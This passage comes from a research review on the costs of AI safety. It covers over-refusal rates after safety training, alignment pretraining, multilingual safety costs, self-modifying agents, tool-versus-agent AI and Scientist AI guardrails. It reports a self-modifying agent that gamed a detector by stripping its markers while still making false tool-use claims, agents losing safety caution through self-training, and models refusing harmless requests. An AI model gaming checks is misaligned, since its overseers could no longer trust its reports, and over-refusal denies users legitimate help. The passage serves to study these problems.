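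With their method, the average score of a reasoning model with seven billion parameters rose from 44.03 to 92.80 on safety tests and fell from 65.50 to 64.82 on general tests. A model with 14 billion parameters improved on both. The MMLU score of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that the method effectively eliminates the tax. But that conclusion rests on comparing each model only with its own starting point, so gains from the extra practice at reasoning could hide a loss.

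Their definition of the tax also leaves out refusals of harmless requests, which are a tax on the user even if the model is as good at mathematics as ever. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless requests on three tests of excessive caution. Afterwards it refused 22.33%, and 39% on the hardest test. Without the training that the researchers had added to reduce such refusals, the average rate was 47.67%. With SafeChain, the model refused only 2% of the harmless requests, but its average on the safety tests in that comparison was 59, against 96 with SAVeR².

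### Good behaviour from the start of training

Safety training might do less damage if the model had less to unlearn. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. A model may imitate this text when its prompt describes it as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was AI-written stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

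The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. On scenarios that the added text covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added text chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that the text did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped less, with rates of 31% and 22%. The benefit of the added text persisted after both models received identical fine-tuning. With a prompt that asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose misaligned actions 34% of the time and the model with the added text 9%.

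Adding the text throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%. Adding it only near the end gave an average of 47% and kept most of the safety benefit. With the text throughout pretraining, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, while the MMLU score fell only from 53% to 51%. With the text added late, the science score was 83% and the MMLU score was 47%.

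Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each model took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and could not measure how much scores vary between runs. Their ability comparison also lacks a model trained on as much AI-written text about a neutral subject, which would show whether the loss had anything to do with alignment. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, which these models were too weak to attempt.

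### The tax in other languages

These averages are mostly about English, and safety training can reduce helpfulness more for speakers of other languages. Yoon and colleagues compared aligned models from four families, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with copies that lacked their safety behaviour. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another model judged which answer was more helpful, and the "safety cost" in each language was how often the judge picked the unaligned copy's answer.

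In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the alignment tax was higher in the other languages than in English, and in Llama 3.3 the gap was smaller. Speakers of many languages got less protection from harmful answers than English speakers and also lost more helpfulness. Chinese speakers often got about as much protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness.

Qwen3 reversed the pattern. Its alignment tax was 57.4% in English and averaged 47.9% in the other languages, because its safety behaviour often failed to engage outside English. A low tax can therefore be a sign that the safety training didn't work.

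Refusals explained most of the aligned models' drop in performance on the questions closest to the boundary of what is dangerous, but little of it on the two easier sets. On those sets, most of the drop came from answers with less practical detail and coverage, and a smaller part came from lower accuracy and clarity. A test that only counts refusals would therefore miss most of the drop on the easier sets.

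Yoon and colleagues checked whether the pattern came from safety training by training two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They added 20,000 English safety examples to one copy's training and 20,000 ordinary instructions to the other's. This is close to the control that *Safety Tax* lacked, because both copies had the same opportunity to forget. The alignment tax was again higher in English (57.9%) than in the other languages (41.6%).

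A figure of 50% could mean no loss in quality, because if the two versions gave equally good answers and the judge never declared a tie, it would pick the unaligned copy half the time. The differences between languages are more informative than the percentages themselves. The judge agreed reasonably well with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, choosing the same answer in 88% to 93% of cases where neither called a tie.

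### The case for an alignment bonus

InstructGPT lost points on benchmarks, but people preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training runs used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

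Bai and colleagues went further, seeing "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment" because aligned models are easier to use and sell. If they are right, developers will align their models out of self-interest and won't need to be persuaded to accept an alignment tax.

The argument is convincing when the alternative is a raw pretrained model, which few people would want as an assistant. It is weaker when the alternative is a model trained only to be helpful. InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, and when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing the staff. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. A model that does what people ask is more useful to all of them, including those who ask for something harmful. Customers may also want something that is not good for others, such as a model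 that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, an example given by Ouyang and colleagues.

Harmlessness and helpfulness also conflict in training. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, and vice versa. Larger models learned both more easily, and the assistants trained on both were very helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful answers, so the two goals are largely compatible. But the alignment tax depends on how these assistants compare with those of a rival developer who copies the helpfulness training and skips the harmlessness training. Whether harmlessness pays for itself depends on the customers. A bank would probably pay more for a chatbot that never insults anyone, but a person who keeps getting refusals on harmless questions might switch to a less careful one.

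Bai and colleagues found a bonus, while the later studies report taxes, even though their models were much more capable than any from 2022. The difference is probably due to the choice of baseline, since Bai and colleagues started with raw pretrained models, which were easy to improve, and the later researchers did not.

Nobody outside the leading companies can run this comparison on the strongest models, because it requires an unaligned version of each model. Yoon and colleagues could study only models with public parameters, the largest of which had 72 billion. These models are far weaker than the best current systems. The tax on those systems could be smaller, if larger models still learn new behaviour with less damage, as they did in 2022. It could also be larger in ways that short questions don't reveal, for example if an agent abandons a long, legitimate task because one step looks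 dangerous.

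## Language models that learn after deployment

Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its parameters. Freezing helps with safety because people use the same parameters that the developers tested. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, says that static parameters build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

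A frozen model can still learn from the text in its context window and from notes that it saves and rereads, but it can't learn anything that requires changing its parameters. Most language-model agents also run inside an ordinary program that gives the model its tools and instructions, and developers can separately allow or forbid changes to that program.

### Learning with fixed parameters

A model's context is all the text it can read while it writes an answer. If a user explains an invented card game and describes three hands, the model can use the explanation to play a fourth, though its parameters stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

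A frozen model can also learn on purpose. In the ten-round game, it could try the unknown option, read the result in its context and then stick with the better option. Unlike LCDT, freezing the model's parameters does not remove its reason to experiment.

The context disappears when the task ends. To keep information for longer, a system can save notes outside the model and put them into the context of a later task. Memory features in products such as ChatGPT generally work this way. Notes are useful only if the system finds the right one at the right time, and the model has to reread them. A 500-word note that a model reads before each of 10,000 answers adds five million words of reading. Information in the parameters adds no computation to later answers, and Fan, He and colleagues (2026) stress this advantage in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*.

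Catastrophic forgetting is the main obstacle to continual learning in a model's parameters, and it also causes some of the damage in safety training. IBM's article lists three common remedies: replaying old data, limiting changes to important parameters, and adding capacity for new skills. Google's Nested Learning instead updates different parts of a model at different speeds and leaves the deepest layers mostly fixed. Hope, a prototype built this way, did better than a standard model on tests of language and common sense, but Goodhart said the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

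Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought continual learning might be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The usual practice of freezing models after training has been slow to change. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik still described systems that stop learning at deployment and depend on engineers to retrain them, according to The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. In November, Fan and colleagues also described language models as trained once and then frozen.

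### Whether language models explore on purpose

The ability to learn from results doesn't help a model that never tries anything new. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models explore without special training. They gave models bandit problems, with the rules and all earlier results in the prompt. Most combinations of model and prompt did not produce reliable exploration. GPT-4 explored well in one setup, in which it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its results so far.

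Tests from 2025 found similar faults. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) summarises them: the agents were greedy, favoured actions that appeared often in their context, and failed to act on things they already knew. Favouring frequent actions makes greed worse. If the known option was chosen in five earlier rounds, a model that copies the most common action will choose it again regardless of the reward.

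The wording of a problem also affects how much language models explore. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the options labels that hinted at how good each option was. Models explored less with these labels, which improved their results when the hints were right and made their results much worse when the hints were wrong. Models also explored substantially more when rewards were negative than when they were positive but otherwise equivalent. A standard bandit algorithm ignores labels, so its guarantees don't apply to a language model on the same problem.

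Developers can train models to explore, for example by having them imitate records of other learning agents. But this training can go wrong. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes how language models trained on bandit problems develop a bias towards exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best now.

Exploration can also appear without a special reward for it. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents on bandit problems and grid worlds only to maximise reward. The agents learned to seek information when they had a memory and the environment had regular patterns, which made past experience useful later. If either was missing, they did not explore. A developer who trains an agent with a memory on repeated tasks may therefore produce deliberate learning without trying to.

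*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) gets a similar effect by letting the agent try again. Suppose an agent gets two tries at the options from the ten-round game and keeps only the better result. Using the known option twice is worth 0.5. Using each option once is worth

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

so exploring is the best way to maximise reward. On Craftax, a large open-ended game, an agent trained on this principle did about as well as one trained by a standard method that pays a bonus for varied actions. Neither of these results is specific to language models, but both suggest that memory and training matter more for exploration than permission to change parameters.

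### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system built to test what changing a model's parameters adds. SEAL gives a model a passage and asks it to list the passage's implications, a list the researchers call a "self-edit". SEAL then trains a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, using an ordinary training procedure, and the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. For each passage, the researchers generated five self-edits, kept the one that led to the best answers, and trained the model to write more like it.

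They used the small model Qwen2.5-7B and measured the percentage of questions it answered correctly after learning either one passage or 200 passages together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
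| The passage and its own list, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With one passage, allowing the model to change its parameters raised its score by 14.3 points, and almost none of that gain came from training on the passage alone. However, the frozen model had to answer without the passage. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could understand in context, so a frozen model with a saved copy would probably have done well. The 14.3 points therefore measure the gain from changing parameters when the model can't look things up.

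Changing the prompt helped as much as SEAL training did. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, it scored 49.4, and SEAL training raised that to 55.6. The training is slow because judging each self-edit requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of 750 trials took about six hours on two H100 processors, and the main result needed two rounds.

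A second experiment tested a skill instead of facts. Llama-3.2-1B, an even smaller model, had to solve visual puzzles after seeing a few solved examples. For each puzzle, it chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. With the examples in its context and no change to its parameters, it solved none. With self-edits, it succeeded in 20% of trials before SEAL training and 72.5% afterwards. A training recipe designed by people succeeded every time, but the researchers used just eight puzzles and picked only ones that this kind of training could solve. The experiment shows that changing parameters can teach a small model something it can't pick up from its context, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

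SEAL did not solve forgetting. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL also let the model choose only its training data and settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with the same limit, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the program around the model.

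### An agent that rewrites its own program

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's parameters frozen and changes the program around it. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

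The system starts with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files. Each cycle has three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Another model reads the records of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the agent writes the improvement into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

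The choice in the first step is partly random. An agent with score α and n working descendants has a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working descendants has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent that it has not yet built on.

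After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix real software problems. The researchers also ran restricted versions and repeated the experiment on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, unchanged | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
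| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the agents still got better at their tasks, but the agent doing the modifying did not improve. This restricted version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, and self-modification added another 11. One run of the full version took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the restricted version. The version that always modified the best agent so far fell short of the full version by a similar amount, much as a greedy learner can miss better options in a bandit problem.

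The agents learned practical changes, such as replacing a few lines instead of rewriting a whole file, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Many of these improvements did not depend on the original model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, improvements made with one model added only about a point with either of two others. The best agent on SWE-bench performed about as well as a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51% of the same tasks.

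All of this happened in a controlled search, before anyone used the agents for real work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent that keeps changing its own tools while it works on a task.

### Rewriting the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its instructions for looking for improvements, which were written for programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that modifies the whole program, including itself.

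The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. In a typical run, the best agents were right on 71% of papers, compared with 63% for an existing system designed by people. When the starting agent made every change, the typical score was zero. The starting agent scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of self-modification. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, where format mattered less, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 with self-modification and to 0.213 without it. On programming, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

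Some of the hyperagents created their own way to save notes. One recorded that an earlier version had been the most accurate at judging papers but "too harsh", that another was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. Later versions read these notes before making changes. A frozen model could also use such notes if a person wrote the program for saving them, so self-modification helped partly by finding out which notes were worth keeping.

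The hyperagents also applied what they had learned about improving themselves to a new subject. The researchers froze the modifying part from earlier runs and used it to improve an agent that graded answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The agent's accuracy rose from zero to 62% in 50 cycles, while the original modifying part typically produced no gain. But when both kinds of system could keep modifying themselves for 200 cycles, the head start made little difference, and the scores were 64% and 61%.

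Fan and colleagues let a model edit its own parameters without any training procedure. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, tools for reading and changing its parameters, and 20 chances to run itself. In eight sessions, each starting from the original parameters, the model withdrew its changes five times and submitted them three times. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one processor.

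The model had often repeated itself until it ran out of space. It did this less after the edit, so the gain seems to come mainly from finishing answers, not from learning new mathematics. Smaller models in the same family did not improve. The nine-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and the two-billion-parameter model made no edit. Banning these weaker models from editing their own parameters would have prevented that loss without giving up any improvement.

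### Testing a system that keeps changing

If a system changes its parameters, program or notes after a safety test, the result may no longer apply. Freezing the parameters removes only one source of change. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a frozen model, yet its agents behaved very differently after 80 cycles.

Safety can decline even if nobody intends it to. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves, and found that safety fell in every model. One agent had avoided risks such as phishing websites, but lost that caution completely after this training. The likely reason is that each step rewarded something other than safety. SEAL keeps self-edits that lead to right answers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that solve programming tasks. Neither method does anything to preserve a cautious habit that doesn't affect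 the score.

A system that modifies itself can also learn to defeat its own test. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool when they had not. One agent soon got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on, without stopping the false claims. Another got the second-highest score by partly solving the real problem. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

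In both projects, the researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, logged changes to the agents' code, and did not let the agents alter how the system chose or tested new versions. The last restriction ruled out any improvements the agents might have made to the search method. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept this restriction in their main experiments partly for safety, and warn that self-improving systems could change faster than people can check them. Fan and colleagues tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. For future systems, they recommend testing every new version for safety as well as performance, and having a person approve it before use.

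That recommendation would turn a single cost into a recurring one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues spent about $350 to run a SWE-bench agent on 60 tasks. If a safety test cost the same, testing all 80 new agents would cost $28,000, more than the original run. A developer could save money by testing only the versions it meant to release, as long as the others stayed in isolation. That would not work for an agent that changes itself while people are using it, because each change reaches users immediately.

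## Systems confined to answering questions

A developer can also restrict a system to answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a tool AI in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in that process would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another route. An agent could do the same calculation, but it would then drive the car itself.

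The writer Gwern Branwen discusses Karnofsky's proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and argues that tools will lose to agents because agents earn more and learn better.

### Why agents might win

The economic argument is mostly that people slow decisions down. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the AI to produce an answer and five for a person to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the decision still takes just over five minutes. Without the person, it would take three seconds. So the faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. People may also stop helping much. Branwen reports that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human's mistakes increasingly decided the games from about 2007.

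A company can also earn more from a system that learns what effects its answers have. YouTube's recommender used to predict the next video a user would watch. YouTube then switched to reinforcement learning, which took later effects into account. One of the researchers called the switch the site's largest single improvement in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Safety researchers want to prevent this kind of influence, but it comes from the same ability that brings in the extra revenue.

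The less obvious argument is that a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug starts to work at one of 1,000 possible doses, and each test shows only whether one dose works. A researcher who picks each dose after seeing the last result can test the middle of the remaining range each time and find the threshold in ten tests. A researcher who fixed the list of doses in advance would need 999 tests to be sure of finding it. Branwen points out that systems can make similar choices at every level: which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. AlphaGo began as a tool that predicted human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

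Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act. The same inequality makes any restriction seem to reduce performance, and it has the same limits here. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

Most of the choices on Branwen's list don't require a system to act in the world. A network that gives some words in a sentence more weight than others is making a choice inside a calculation, and AlphaGo practised on a simulated board. A developer could allow all of these choices and still forbid the system to take actions such as sending an email. The system then couldn't learn from real experiments or from its effects on its users. This is a smaller loss than Branwen's argument suggests, but companies and scientists would want much of what is lost.

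A tool may also recommend that it be run as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes how this could happen when someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have, since those resources include the AI itself.

### Services and scientists

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals, and proposed a growing collection of services instead. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. A translation service, for example, finishes the document and stops. Services can produce agents, but Drexler denies that agents are a "natural or necessary engine of progress", in a passage quoted in *Comprehensive AI services*. Choosing training data and designing networks could be services too, which would answer much of Branwen's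 argument about learning. This idea doesn't answer the economic argument, because somebody who wants a machine to earn money unsupervised wants an agent. Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought the model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very differently from anything in the original forecast.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system with no goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more powerful AI safely.

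A system can pick up goals even if nobody lets it act. Branwen noticed that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two training rules meant to prevent this. The first, contextualisation, turns most texts into records of who claimed what. "The earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote on this date that the earth is flat", so the system learns to explain why someone made the claim instead of repeating it. The second, consequence invariance, means that training never depends on what happens after the system gives an answer. YouTube's recommender would break this rule because it learns from how viewers respond to its recommendations.

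When the predictor checks an agent's action, a guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the action. If p₁ is the probability of harm if the action goes ahead and p₀ the probability if it doesn't, the guardrail blocks the action when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where α is a limit that people set. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. Suppose the predictor expects a serious failure with probability 2% if the company installs the patch and 1% if it doesn't. The left side is then about 0.70, so a limit of 0.5 would block the patch and a limit of 1 would allow it. If leaving the software unpatched were more dangerous, the left side would be negative and the patch would go through. The rule measures relative risk, so a limit of 1 would also block an action that raised the chance of harm from one in a billion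 to three in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm behind this guardrail. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and training doesn't reward that. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 approvals, and a flawed predictor wrongly approves one harmful step in ten. If its mistakes are independent, it will approve the whole plan with probability 10⁻²⁰. But if the data contain nothing about some new kind of attack, the predictor might approve all 20 steps for the same reason. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, or people who misuse an honest predictor. It also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They list what contextualisation must achieve but don't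 give a finished method for it.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In late November 2026, LawZero's list of research contained theoretical papers and one experiment on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI and no benchmark results. In the experiment, researchers disturbed models' internal calculations for one sentence, and models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify which sentence it was. This bears on whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training the main components. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported in September that Canada would contribute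 C$150 million and Germany €100 million.

So nobody has measured Scientist AI's alignment tax, but part of it is easy to foresee. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said at the launch that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that training it would take resources on the scale of the leading AI systems. If each check uses as much computing power as the action it covers, checking every action is a tax of 100%. Checking only the riskiest tenth would lower the tax to 10%, but someone would first have to identify those actions.

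### Whether a predictor can do science

Bengio and colleagues claim that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning, because probabilities are enough to design experiments. In the drug example, they are right. A researcher can ask the predictor how likely each dose is to work, given the results so far, and then test the dose whose probability is closest to 50%. That takes ten tests, as many as the best agent would need. More generally, the most informative experiment e is the one with the largest value of

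$$I(e) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(\theta \mid o, e)\big]$$

where θ is the unknown fact, o is the result of the experiment, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Testing the middle dose is worth one bit, and the whole problem contains just under ten. Testing a dose that has only a 10% chance of working is worth 0.47 bits. The predictor supplies the probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code can choose the experiment.

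The system can also learn from the results without acting, because the researcher can include them in the next question. Adding them to the training data is riskier, because the safety argument requires training to depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's starting assumptions, with no feedback from its own answers. If those answers determine which experiments people run, and the results go into the next round of training, the system indirectly chooses what it learns from. That comes close to the feedback loop that Bengio and colleagues want to rule out.

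Choosing an experiment is also only part of science, since a person or machine has to carry it out. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems linked to automated laboratories that propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes one such system, Albert. It has an explorer that makes the first observations, a theorist that proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, and a director that picks the next hypothesis to test. Scientist AI could help the theorist and the director, but the full loop would still be an agent.

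LawZero accepts this. In its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can inspect searches and uses tools, and the guardrail withholds answers that look too risky. Confining action to code that people can read may well be safer, but it doesn't show that science can do without agents. If people run every experiment instead, they bring back the delay in Branwen's economic argument.

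Finding good theories is hard for any system. Bengio and colleagues compare it to mapping all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, since the best theory may lie somewhere nobody has looked. They suggest starting with every theory human scientists have proposed. The claim that a predictor can match agents is therefore convincing for choosing among known hypotheses, but it is untested for the rest of science and will remain so until someone trains a Scientist AI.

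### A program that does the opposite

Scientist AI gives probabilities, and it can be wrong. A stricter rule would have a system answer only when it cannot be wrong and otherwise say "don't know". In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, so a system that follows this rule must fail on some problems that people can solve. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

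The proof adapts work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing from the 1930s. Take any accurate system, A, that always gives the same answer to the same question. Now write a program, G, that asks A whether G will halt, which means finish instead of running forever. G then does the opposite of what A predicts:

| A's answer | What G does | Was A right? |
|---|---|---|
| "It halts" | Runs forever | No |
| "It doesn't halt" | Halts | No |
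| "Don't know" | Halts | A made no claim |

A is never wrong, so it has to say "don't know", and G halts. A person who trusts A can work this out in a few lines without running anything. A can't say that G halts, even if it can follow the same reasoning, because G would then run forever.

The person's advantage over A is that G doesn't query them, and they need not be cleverer than A. If a program queried Alice and did the opposite of what she answered, she couldn't answer correctly either, but Bob could if he trusted her never to be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't remove the problem, because someone can write another program that queries the new version.

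If A might never finish answering, G could wait forever. The full proof avoids this with a program that takes two inputs, another program P and a written record of A at work. If the record shows A concluding that P always halts, the program runs P on the same two inputs and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, the program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always halts. But if a record showed A reaching that conclusion about the program itself, then the program, given its own text and that record, would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. No such record can exist, so A never concludes that the program always halts, even if A's answers are partly random.

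Time limits don't remove the difficulty. Suppose the program G asks the system A whether G will still be running after a billion steps, stops if A says yes, and otherwise runs forever. If A works for much less than a billion steps, it has to say "don't know". But a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G will still be running. A can safely give the right answer only by taking about a billion steps.

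The proof also applies to safety checks. A program can run a checker on itself, do harm if the checker approves it, and otherwise do nothing. A checker that always finishes, does no harm itself and is never wrong cannot approve this program, even though the program is harmless without that approval.

### How much depends on "never"

Under these definitions, a system lacks human-level reasoning if there is even one problem it can't solve. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that programs which call the system may not be far-fetched once AI is used for everything. A code checker could easily be given software that calls it, but to cause the problem, the software would also have to contradict the checker's answer, and probably only an attacker would write it that way. A company could send such cases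 to a person. In the simplest version, the person wouldn't even need to trust the system, because they could run G and see that it stops.

The theorem compares the system with what people can prove, so it no longer applies if A makes even rare errors. Suppose A is wrong about one program in a million. It still can't answer correctly about G, because saying "it halts" makes G run forever. But G might be one of the programs that A gets wrong, so a person can be confident that G halts but can't prove it.

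Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a different relaxation, which doesn't help. The system answers "halts" with probability p and has to be roughly calibrated, meaning that p is within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting. They describe a program that asks the system many times whether the program will halt, runs forever if "halts" seems to come up more than half the time, and otherwise stops. If p is 0.8, the program halts at most 1% of the time. If p is 0.2, it halts at least 99% of the time. Both answers are wrong by at least 0.79. The system can meet the standard only by never saying "halts", although the program then halts at least 99% of the time. The paper concludes that the system must always abstain, but its definition would also allow "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. The limit therefore still holds if every answer may be slightly off, but not if a few answers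 may be completely wrong.

### What caution costs in practice

Real language models are often wrong, and their developers have to decide when a model should say "I don't know" rather than answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists results for five more OpenAI models, also from 2025 or earlier. The last column subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

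| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% | 15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% | 8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% | −8 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% | −20 |

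o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1/25 of the credit for a right one. The two-point gap doesn't show exactly how much caution lowers accuracy, because the models differ in other ways too. But if gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed at every question it skipped, and got one guess in twenty right, its accuracy would have risen to 24.6%, above o4-mini's.

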